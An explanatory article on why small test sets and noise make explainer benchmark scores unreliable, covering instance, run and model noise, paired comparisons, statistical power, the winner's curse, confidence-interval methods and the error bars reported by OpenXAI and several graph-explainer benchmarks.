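# Small evaluation sets and high variance in benchmarks of explainers: when reported explanation scores cannot be trusted

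## What an explainer benchmark measures and where its noise comes from

An explainer is a method that produces an account of why a machine-learning model gave a certain output, or of what some part of the model does. Researchers build explainers because modern models, especially neural networks, have too many learned parameters for anyone to understand them by inspecting the parameters directly. Many explainers exist, and they often disagree. Researchers usually choose between them with a benchmark, which runs each explainer on a set of test items, scores every explanation and ranks the explainers by average score. Each test item, called an instance, may be an image, a text, a graph, a pair of prompts or a single feature inside a model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed automatic ways of scoring explanations and sorted the metrics from 362 relevant publications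 into 41 groups.

Many of these scores are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model relies on. Faithfulness is hard to check because a full answer key would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, and anyone who had that knowledge would have little need for the explainer.

Suppose a bank's classifier takes four facts about a loan applicant (savings, loan amount, loan duration and age) and returns a probability of default. For one applicant it returns 0.90. Explainer A ranks the facts by importance as savings, loan amount, duration, age. Explainer B ranks them as loan amount, age, savings, duration. Both rankings look sensible, but the first would lead us to advise the applicant to save more, and the second to borrow less. We can't tell from the rankings alone which one better describes the classifier.

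A and B are feature attribution methods, which give each input feature (a column in a table, a word, a pixel) a number for its influence on the output. Some methods compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. Others alter the input and record how the output changes. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's contribution averaged over all combinations of the other features. With d features, the exact calculation needs 2^(d−1) combinations for each feature, so the software usually samples them. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced a method of the same name for images. It covers a picture with thousands of random masks and gives higher scores to the pixels that were visible when the model's confidence was high. The scores form a heat map over the image, called a saliency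 map.

A language model is a graph of components joined by edges, and circuit discovery is the search for a small part of that graph, called a circuit, that carries out some task, such as completing a sentence with a year later than the one in the prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) describes a procedure in which the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt, replaces the signal on one edge with the signal it carries under a corrupted prompt, and measures how much the output changes. The researcher repeats this for every edge and averages the changes over many prompt pairs to give each edge an importance score. A selection rule then keeps the most important edges. Because the exact version is slow, most researchers estimate the scores from gradients.

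The remaining family of explainers produces sentences. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of what each neuron in the older model GPT-2 responds to. More recent work mostly describes the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers (the features), nearly all of them zero at any moment. Features tend to be easier to interpret than single neurons, but Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that there can be millions of them, too many to label by hand. Here the explainer is the language model that writes the description, and the instance is the feature or neuron it describes.

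### How one explanation gets a score

The deletion score, as Petsiuk and colleagues defined it, needs no answer key. The evaluator removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explainer ranks most important, and reruns the model after each removal until none are left. The score is the area under the curve of the model's output against the fraction of features removed. A lower score is better, because the output drops early if the explainer has found what the model relies on. For the loan applicant, "removing" a fact could mean replacing it with the value of an average applicant.

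| Facts removed | Output, explainer A's order | Output, explainer B's order |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 (savings) | 0.70 (loan amount) |
| 2 | 0.30 (loan amount) | 0.65 (age) |
| 3 | 0.20 (duration) | 0.20 (savings) |
| 4 | 0.10 (age) | 0.10 (duration) |
| Area under the curve | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Explainer A does better on this applicant by about 0.14. This gap between two explainers on the same instance is called their paired difference. Insertion reverses the procedure by starting from a blank or blurred input and adding the top features first, so a higher area is better.

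A ground-truth score compares the explanation with an answer the researchers already know, either because the model is simple enough to read or because they built the data themselves. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models of tabular data, includes feature agreement, which is the share of the explainer's top K features that are also in the true top K. If the bank's classifier relies most on savings and loan amount, then with K = 2 explainer A scores 1 and explainer B scores 0.5.

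Neither method works when the description is a sentence, so Bills and colleagues tested descriptions by prediction. A second language model receives the description and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the correlation between predicted and true activity. Suppose the neuron's true activations on five tokens are 0, 8, 0, 6 and 0, and the second model predicts 0, 9, 0, 2 and 0. The model has found the right tokens but underestimated the activity on one of them, and the correlation is 0.88. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that most descriptions of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly by this measure, and a little over 1,000 reached 0.8. Paulo and colleagues have since added several scores that need less compute, which mostly test whether a description helps a model tell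 texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.

### From scores to a ranking

An explainer's benchmark score is the average of its scores over the instances. On ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues reported average deletion scores, where lower is better, of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a method that slides a grey square over the image. RISE ranks first, and LIME beats Grad-CAM by 0.0015 before rounding. We can't tell from the averages alone whether LIME would still beat Grad-CAM on another set of photographs.

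How much single scores vary and how much their average varies are different quantities that people often confuse. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) separates them with a medical example. A researcher measures blood sugar in 36 randomly chosen people and finds a mean of 106 and a standard deviation of 30. The standard deviation measures the spread of the individual values. If they follow the bell curve, about 95% of people lie within two standard deviations of the mean, from 46 to 166. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, here 30/6 = 5. The 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors either side of the mean, from 96 to 116. In about 95 of every 100 such studies, the interval would contain the true population mean.

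With 144 people instead of 36, the standard deviation would stay near 30, because people would vary as much as before, but the standard error would fall to 2.5. The same arithmetic holds for images and deletion scores if the test set is treated as a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this assumption explicit for tests of language models. It treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger imagined population of questions, whose average is what the researcher wants to know. Anyone who claims that one explainer is better than another on more than the 50 images tested is making the same assumption.

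### Where the noise comes from

Scores depend partly on which instances happen to be in the test set, and this variation is called instance noise. Almost any explainer does well on images of a single object on a plain background, but a test set with a larger share of cluttered images gives all explainers worse scores.

Run noise is the variation in results when the work is repeated on the same instance and the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a German credit dataset, in which a classifier rejects an applicant with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run, with the same classifier and applicant, ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest. The runs differ because SHAP fills in the features it leaves out with values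 from other people's records, and each run draws a fresh sample of those records. In the description family, run noise can also come from the scorer, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently the second time.

Model noise comes from retraining the explained model with a different random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the seed can change the starting weights, the order of the training data and any random regularisation (deliberate randomness in training that discourages memorising). Two models trained with different seeds may be equally accurate and still rely on different features. Averaging their attributions can hide how much the models disagree. To separate model noise from run noise, Hwang and colleagues use separate seeds for training and for the explainer,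 and vary one at a time.

In Miller's analysis, the variance of an average over n instances is the variance between instances plus the average variance within an instance, all divided by n. Running the explainer K times on each instance and averaging the results divides the within-instance part by K, but only adding instances reduces the between-instance part. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models, calling the within-instance part "prediction noise" and the between-instance part "data noise". Neither more runs nor more instances will reduce model noise. If a benchmark uses a single trained network, that network's quirks are present in every instance and every run, and only training more networks will expose them.

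A "±" means little unless the reader knows what varied. Petsiuk and colleagues' table gives RISE's score as 0.1076 ± 0.0005, where 0.0005 is the standard deviation over three runs. This measures the noise from RISE's random masks. It does not measure how the score would change with other photographs, so it is not a margin of error for the ranking.

Scores also depend on pipeline choices, which are not random. For deletion, the evaluator must choose what replaces a removed pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues considered constant grey, blur and cropping, and noted that each can introduce false evidence. For example, the classifier may mistake an oval patch revealed on a plain canvas for a balloon. They used constant values for deletion and blur for insertion. In circuit discovery, the analyst chooses how to corrupt the prompts, how to average and where to set the cutoff. For feature descriptions,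 *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the body of text, the explainer model and the wording of the description. It also varied the random draw of example texts, which is a source of ordinary run noise.

### Errors that more instances do not remove

Instance noise and run noise are random errors, which are as likely to raise a score as to lower it and get smaller when scores are averaged. Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time. *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias for studies included*, a guide for reviews of environmental research, attributes systematic error to flaws in a study's design or conduct, whereas a larger sample often reduces random error.

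Agarwal and colleagues describe a systematic error that had affected earlier benchmarks with artificial data. Suppose the researchers generate labels that depend only on features A and B, and so take A and B as the true explanation. Suppose also that C and D are correlated with A and B. A model trained on these data may use C and D and still be very accurate. An explainer that correctly reports C and D then gets a bad mark, on this instance and on the next ten thousand. The confidence interval becomes very narrow around the wrong number. (Their own generator makes the features independent to prevent this.)

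Deletion has a milder bias. It favours explainers whose maps pick out small, sharp regions, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), while insertion favours maps that are more spread out. A ranking by deletion alone therefore partly reflects sharpness, however many images are used.

A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Hwang and colleagues found that one way of running SHAP, which replaces the background records with a few cluster averages, makes the attributions much steadier from run to run. But these attributions can differ sharply from those SHAP gives with the full set of records, so they may be reliable answers to a slightly different question. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) also warns that a high stability score often reflects resistance to small changes in the input rather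 than faithfulness.

Validity is also harder to attribute to a benchmark itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes from educational testing the view that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score. A deletion score may be good evidence that a map finds pixels whose greying-out lowers the output, but poor evidence that the map shows a doctor what the model saw. Statistics on the spread of scores can show whether the scores are steady enough for either conclusion to be worth discussing, but not which conclusion is valid. Van der Ben and colleagues limited themselves to the question of steadiness, testing the reliability of description scores and leaving validity open.

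An explanation can change a lot while its benchmark score stays nearly the same, and the reverse can also happen. Méloux and colleagues searched for the Greater-Than circuit, which completes a sentence with a later year, in a small Llama model under seven settings of the search method. In six of the seven, the circuit error, which is the share of prompts where the circuit's answer differs from the full model's, was 0.19 or 0.20. A benchmark would have recorded nearly the same result for all six, but the circuits differed widely. Their overlap with a median circuit, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.086 to 1. Van der Ben and colleagues found the reverse with feature descriptions, which stayed close in meaning across their test conditions while the scores of individual features changed a great deal. The average score over all features often hid these changes, because some features' scores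 rose as others fell.

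## How many test instances a comparison needs

A benchmark with few instances can rank the worse of two explainers first by chance. How often this happens depends on the size of the true difference between them, how much scores vary between instances, and whether the two explainers do poorly on the same instances.

In a made-up example, we compare explainers A and B on photographs by insertion score, where higher is better. Across all photographs of the kind we care about, A would average 0.60 and B 0.57, so A is better by 0.03. For both explainers, the scores of single photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25. The correlation between A's and B's scores on the same photograph is 0.6.

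### The standard error of a score and of a difference

The standard error of a benchmark score is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual scores and n is the number of scores averaged. The variances of independent scores add, so the sum of n scores, each with variance σ², has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, and the standard error is the square root of this.

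With 50 photographs the standard error is 0.25/√50 = 0.035, and the 95% confidence interval around A's score extends about 0.07 either way.

Now suppose we test A on 50 photographs and B on 50 different ones. The two averages are independent, so the variance of their difference is again the sum of the two variances, and its standard error is 0.05. We do better by testing both explainers on the same 50 photographs and taking the paired difference d (A minus B) for each one. Its variance is

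Var(d) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between the two explainers' scores. Here that gives 0.0625 + 0.0625 − 0.075 = 0.05, so the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.224. The standard error of their average is 0.224/√50 = 0.032.

Pairing helps because of the last term in the formula. A dog on a lawn may score 0.85 with A and 0.81 with B, while a crowded street scores 0.35 and 0.33. The scores differ by about half a point between the two photographs, but the paired differences are 0.04 and 0.02 because each photograph's difficulty cancels out. With ρ = 0, pairing would not reduce the variance, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that a negative correlation would increase it. When both explainers have the same standard deviation, pairing reduces the variance as much as multiplying the number of instances by 1/(1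 − ρ) would, a factor of 2.5 in our example.

Over repeated studies of 50 photographs, the observed difference would roughly follow a bell curve centred on 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.032. Zero is 0.95 standard deviations below the centre, so the worse explainer would appear better in about 17% of studies. If each explainer were tested on separate photographs, this would rise to about 27%.

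Reversals like this are easy to produce with real data. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) compared methods of choosing which video frames to show a question-answering model. Lin drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from a set of 900. In 35.8% of the subsets, the difference between methods had the opposite sign from the difference over all 900 questions.

Readers who compare the two explainers' error bars by eye lose the benefit of pairing. Suppose the averages measured in a study of 440 photographs exactly equal the true averages. The separate 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.577 to 0.623 for A and from 0.547 to 0.593 for B, but the interval for the paired difference runs from 0.009 to 0.051 and excludes zero.

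### The smallest difference a study can detect

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. With 50 paired instances, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 × 0.032 = 0.062, which is twice the true difference in our example. A study's power is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a real one exists. Here the power is about 16%, so roughly five out of six such studies would miss the difference.

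By convention, researchers aim for 80% power. In a bell curve, 80% of the area lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre, so the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above the significance threshold. This gives the minimum detectable difference:

minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

With 50 paired instances it is 2.8 × 0.032, or about 0.09. To find the number of instances for a chosen true difference δ, we substitute the formula for the standard error and solve for n:

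n = 2.8² × Var(d) / δ²

Detecting a true difference of δ = 0.03 takes about 440 paired instances, or about 1,090 instances per explainer if the comparison is unpaired. Because the formula divides by δ², detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many instances.

Someone who only has to pick an explainer, without having to convince others, can use fewer test instances. With 150 paired instances, the worse explainer would get the better score about 5% of the time.

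Miller applies the same formula to tests of language models, finds that detecting a difference of 0.03 takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the paired difference, but Miller's stated assumptions (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which lowers the number of questions to about 727.

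Many established benchmarks in language processing were too small for the differences researchers wanted to measure. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated minimum detectable differences for a popular collection of tests. In one of these, MRPC, models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the test set has 1,725 items. A new model would have had to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 percentage points for a study to have 80% power. Papers that claimed an improvement on MRPC reported an average gain of 0.6 points.

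*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares automatic scores with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the model to give another answer. The paper calculates that its 25 or 30 explanations per dataset gave 80% power only for correlations of 0.5 or more. It argues that this is enough for a first study, since a metric that correlates only weakly with human ratings would be a poor replacement for them. This argument doesn't carry over to rankings of explainers, where the differences that matter may be small.

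The δ in the formula should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice, chosen before the study. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) instead estimates power afterwards, by resampling the observed scores 1,000 times and counting significant results. Card and colleagues advise against computing power from a study's own outcome. If the observed difference is too large by chance, the power estimate based on it will also be too high.

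### What reruns can and can't replace

Up to this point the standard deviation of 0.25 has mixed instance noise and run noise, and the example has ignored model noise. The law of total variance separates them. It splits the variance of any quantity into the variance between groups and the average variance within groups. We first group scores by trained model, and then, for each model, by instance. For a benchmark score based on one trained model, n instances and K runs per instance, this gives

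Var(benchmark score) = σ²_model + σ²_instance / n + σ²_run / (nK)

Here σ²_model is the variance across retrained models of each model's average score over all possible instances. For a given model, σ²_instance is the variance across instances of the score averaged over many runs, and σ²_run is the variance across runs on the same instance. The formula also holds for the average paired difference if each σ² is computed from differences instead of scores.

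Suppose that in our example, 0.03 of the variance of 0.05 comes from instances and 0.02 from runs. Suppose also that A's true advantage over B varies between retrained networks with a standard deviation of 0.02, so it might be 0.05 on one network and 0.01 on another. The table shows the standard error of the average paired difference for several designs.

| Networks | Instances per network | Runs per instance | Explanations per explainer | SE, for the networks tested | SE, for retrained networks in general |
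|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 50 (new ones each time) | 1 | 500 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

Running the explainer ten times on each of 50 instances, instead of once, lowers the standard error from 0.032 to 0.025, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.024. Spreading the same 500 explanations over 500 instances lowers it to 0.010. Repeated runs are still useful when instances are scarce, for example because experts must label each one. A benchmark also needs at least two runs on some instances to measure how much scores vary between runs.

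Treating 50 instances run ten times as 500 instances makes the standard error too small. Putting all 500 paired differences into σ/√n gives about 0.010, when the correct value is 0.025. An observed difference of 0.03 would then seem to be three standard errors from zero (p = 0.003), when it is only 1.2 (p = 0.24). Statisticians call this mistake pseudo-replication. Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to test questions, and recommends averaging the answers to each question first and then computing the standard error across questions.

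In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used SHAP and LIME to explain a classifier's predictions for 120 people in a census dataset. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around one input. Three runs of SHAP and five of LIME on each of nine versions of the data produced 8,640 explanations, but Patel correctly treated the 120 people as the independent units. The significance tests used each person's median over runs, and the confidence intervals came from resampling people rather than individual explanations.

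The independent unit isn't always obvious. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* used 200 random images for each of three seeds and tested the results as 600 samples per group. If a seed only determines which images to draw, the sample size is about 600, less any repeated images. If each seed also trains a new network, the 600 scores come from three networks, and a claim about networks of that type has a sample size closer to three.

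Different instances can also be too similar to count separately. Several images may come from the same patient, or several prompts from the same template. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but a formula that allows for the correlation between questions about the same passage gave 1.34.

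Run noise can be shared between instances too. The last term of the variance formula has n in the denominator on the assumption that each instance gets fresh random draws. If the software uses one set of masks, or one sample of background records, for the whole test set, a lucky draw may improve the scores on many instances at once, and adding instances will not average out this shared noise.

Researchers often measure run noise by running the whole benchmark a few times and reporting the standard deviation of the totals, as Petsiuk and colleagues did with three runs of RISE. This gives an imprecise estimate. In a simulated example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, with 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimated from the five totals was about 500 times more variable than the one estimated from the spread within each question. Using the spread within each question only works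 if the random draws are independent between questions. They are when a model samples its answers, but not when each run retrains the model with a new seed, because a retrained network may do better or worse on many questions at once.

With 5,000 instances on a single network, the standard error for that network is tiny, but for retrained networks in general it stays at 0.020, nearly all of it from model noise. If the true advantage is 0.03, a study of one network could easily find no advantage or one twice as large. A researcher who has trained only one network cannot estimate σ²_model from its scores, and so cannot fill in the last column of the table. Testing ten networks on 50 new instances each takes the same 500 explanations as testing one network on 500 instances, but nearly halves the standard error for retrained networks in general.

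### How large these components are for language models

Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares more than 100,000 pairs of language models on many tests to measure instance noise and run noise. It finds that run noise is usually larger than instance noise for paired differences. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from instance noise was typically less than half that from run noise.

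Averaging over repeated answers is unusually effective when combined with pairing. Pairing depends on the correlation between the two models' scores, which is weakened by their independent random errors. Averaging reduces these errors and so raises the correlation. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. For two typical models that solve about half of them, Wang calculates that the gap must reach 11 percentage points to be significant if the comparison is unpaired and uses one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

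The formula also applies to explainers, but the proportions of instance noise and run noise may differ. All of Wang's data come from language models that choose their words partly at random, on tests that mark answers right or wrong. A gradient method with no random step has no run noise, so repeating it is pointless. For SHAP or RISE, the run noise depends on how many samples the user draws. Even among language models, the proportions change with the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, Wang found more instance noise than run noise when the models sampled their answers conservatively, and the reverse when they sampled more freely. The total noise stayed about the same.

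If an explainer has random steps, the average of K runs on an instance contains 1/K of the run variance, so the variance of these averages across instances overstates the instance noise. Subtracting σ²_run/K, as Wang's paper does, corrects this. Without the correction, estimates of instance noise from five answers per question were off by about 70% in one of Wang's tests, even with 2,000 questions.

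### Why the winner looks better than it is

Most benchmarks compare more than two explainers, and the one at the top is likely to be there partly by luck. Suppose ten explainers all have a true average of 0.60, with the same standard deviation and correlations as before. A correlation of 0.6 means that 60% of the variance in their scores is common to all ten, so it raises or lowers them together and does not affect their ranking. The remaining 40% gives each explainer its own error, with a standard deviation of 0.25 × √0.4 / √50 = 0.022 at 50 instances. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top score therefore overstates that explainer's true average by about 0.034, which is more than the true difference between A and B in our first example.

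The best and worst of these ten identical explainers would differ by 0.069 on average. This exceeds the 0.062 threshold for a significant difference, but the threshold assumes that we chose the two explainers before seeing the scores. Anyone who compares many pairs needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

This overestimate is known as the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied it in rankings of language models in *SOTA or Luck?* and proved that, when several entries are equally good, the winner's overestimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of instances therefore halves it. In our example, about 590 instances would reduce it to 0.01.

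Xu and colleagues also estimate the excess from the data. They repeatedly draw a random set of tasks, rank the models again, and record how far each new winner's score exceeds its score on the full test. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks and had 173 entries at the time, the two leaders were tied at 79.2%. Each came first in only about 30% of the resampled rankings. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated excess of 0.9 points.

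A simpler remedy is to choose the winner on one set of instances and report its score on another. Xu and colleagues used such a split to check their correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the half of the tasks used to choose it differed from its score on the other half by an average of 2.4 points. Their correction reduced the average difference to 0.7 points.

Publishing only significant results exaggerates differences in a similar way, even with only two explainers. In our first example, a study with 50 paired instances gets a significant result only if the observed difference is above 0.062 (or, rarely, below −0.062). The significant differences would average 0.078, or 2.6 times the true value. With 440 instances, they would average about 12% above the true value.

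In a comparable example from Card and colleagues, two language models agree on 90% of 500 test items, and one is better by 2 percentage points. The comparison has about 25% power, and its significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1. At very low power, even the direction of a significant difference becomes unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by the statisticians Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power. Its significant results were 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

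The medical guide also describes how planning the next study from such a result can make that study too small. In our example, a researcher who believed the published difference of 0.078 would calculate that 64 paired instances are enough. With that many, the chance of detecting the true difference of 0.03 is about 19%, so the second study would probably fail to replicate the first, even though explainer A really is better.

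Developing a method on a small test set can also exaggerate its advantage. Lin used 200 of the 900 video questions during development. Three of the four differences Lin examined were larger on those 200 than on the full set, by up to 3.8 times, and the fourth changed sign.

### Confidence intervals for small test sets

The intervals above rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. The number of scores needed for this depends on that distribution. We can check an interval method by measuring its coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value.

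Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage for tests that mark answers right or wrong. They simulated 80,000 sets of results, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, from models whose true accuracy they had set. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. Intervals for comparisons between two models also had too little coverage, whether the comparisons were paired or not.

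Explainer scores can also be right or wrong, such as whether the explainer's top feature is the model's true top feature. If an explainer is right on all 20 test instances, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the usual formula gives an interval of zero width around 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every true accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Here both run from about 84% to 100%. For paired comparisons of right-or-wrong scores, they recommend a Bayesian model of the two sets of answers together.

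Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw n instances at random from the n in the test set, allowing repeats, and average their scores. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the percentile interval. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it can't add information that the test set lacks. If all 20 answers are right, every resample will average 100%. If the explainer fails badly on one instance in a hundred and a test set of 30 happens not to include such an instance, no resample will include one either.

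The percentile interval also tends to be too narrow for small samples. With 10 scores drawn from a normal distribution, it is about 18% narrower than Student's t interval, which replaces the factor 1.96 with a larger one to allow for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) reviews theoretical results that also suggest the interval is too narrow, and reports that coverage in simulations is usually below the intended level and approaches it as the sample grows.

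Better versions of the bootstrap exist, but the right one depends on the type of score. For proportions, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the percentile interval erratic when the true accuracy was 90% or 95%. Adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data gave acceptable coverage at every sample size tested. The BCa interval, which adjusts the end points for bias and skew, was reliable when there were more than 50 items and the true accuracy was below 90%.

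For averages of continuous scores, *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) rules out BCa in small samples. Student's t interval did well on symmetric data, even with many extreme values, but badly on skewed data. The paper's alternatives are variants of the bootstrap t, which divides the difference between each resample's mean and the original sample mean by that resample's standard error, then uses quantiles of these ratios in place of the factor 1.96. Two variants, the power law and the beta bootstrap t, balanced coverage and interval width reasonably well.

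These results favour Student's t interval for most paired comparisons of deletion or insertion scores. If two explainers are about equally good and fail in similar ways, large differences favour each about equally often, so the paired differences are roughly symmetric. This holds even though each explainer's own scores may be strongly skewed, with most near the top of the scale and a few near the bottom. A histogram of the differences will show whether they are symmetric. If most are zero and a few are large, no interval from 50 instances is very reliable.

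It is harder to say how far this holds for real scores. The closest evidence comes from medical imaging, where researchers often score each image by how much the region a model outlines overlaps with the region an expert outlined. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested several interval methods on 24 tasks with 19 models each. Reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric, the averaging method and the task. So there is no single number of instances above which the usual formula is safe.

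For scores with fixed limits, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the methods André and colleagues describe, guarantees coverage at any sample size using only those limits. But for paired differences between −1 and 1 and 50 instances, it gives an interval of ±0.38, which is too wide to be of much use here. Student's t gives ±0.064.

Miller says the central limit theorem is enough for tests with many questions and the bootstrap is usually unnecessary. Bowyer and colleagues agree about tests with thousands of questions, but argue that methods that also work for small tests are just as easy to use. For the comparison of A and B on 50 instances, the choice of method matters little if the differences are roughly symmetric. Replacing the normal factor of 1.96 with the Student's t factor of 2.01 widens the interval from ±0.062 to ±0.064, and both are far too wide to detect a difference of 0.03.

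### The variances have to come from data

We can't determine from theory whether 0.25 and 0.6 are realistic. The number of instances needed depends heavily on both, as the following table shows for a 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Standard deviation of scores | Correlation between explainers | True difference | Paired instances needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 110 |
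| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 440 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 760 |
| 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 1,120 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 3,920 |

Theory gives only an upper limit on the standard deviation. For scores between 0 and 1, that limit is 0.5, reached when half are 0 and half are 1. If the two explainers' scores are also uncorrelated, a difference of 0.03 needs about 4,360 paired instances. The true requirement might be 110, so few researchers would want to plan for that many.

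A pilot study gives only a rough estimate of the variance, especially if the study is small. Suppose a researcher scores both explainers on 20 instances and finds that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.224. If the differences follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.17 to 0.33, so the comparison could need anywhere from about 250 to 930 instances. Instance-by-instance scores from an earlier study of the same explainers on similar data would narrow this range without any further scoring, if they were published.

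## How many instances published studies use and what they report

Published benchmarks score explainers on between a few dozen and several thousand instances, and in some it is unclear what the error bars measure. In the earlier example, detecting a difference of 0.03 took about 440 paired instances. By the same formula, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.063 with 100 instances, 0.020 with 1,000, and 0.009 with 5,000.

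### Four benchmarks and their error bars

The table below compares OpenXAI, the benchmark for tabular data by Agarwal and colleagues, with three benchmarks for graph neural networks. These networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule or a set of linked web pages, and build a description of each node from those of its neighbours. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compares twelve methods of explaining why a network puts a node in a certain class. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) tests explainers on real molecules. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) tests eight explainers on predictions about nodes and edges. These four benchmarks are not a representative sample of the field.

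| Benchmark | Instances scored | Runs of each explainer | Trained models | What the ± stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI (Agarwal and colleagues) | First 1,000 test records of each of 8 datasets | No repeats in the main results | 1 logistic regression and 1 neural network per dataset | Standard error over instances |
| GraphFramEx (Amara and colleagues) | 100 test nodes per dataset | 5 seeds | Unclear whether each seed retrains the network | "Mean and variance" over the 5 seeds |
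| B-XAIC (Proszewska and colleagues) | About 5,000 test molecules, 7 tasks | Not stated | 6 network designs, number of trainings not stated | Standard deviation, probably over tasks |
| Measuring What Matters (Nerini and colleagues) | 100 nodes or edges in each of 10 tasks | 30 to 100 pairs per instance, to measure stability | 2 network designs | Not defined, probably the spread between datasets |

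OpenXAI's standard errors measure how much a benchmark score might change if it were computed on other people's records. They leave out model noise, because each dataset has only one neural network. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, Gradient × Input has a feature agreement of 0.205 ± 0.00 and SHAP has 0.195 ± 0.00. Because of rounding, ±0.00 could be any standard error below 0.005. In an unpaired comparison, the gap between the two scores is 1.4 times the standard error of the difference if both standard errors are just under 0.005, and 7 times if both are 0.001.

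The number of instances is also doubtful for two of the eight datasets. Agarwal and colleagues report results for the first 1,000 test instances of each dataset, but German Credit has only 1,000 records and the Pima diabetes data have 768. The models must have been trained on some of these records, so either the test sets had fewer than 1,000 instances or they included training data.

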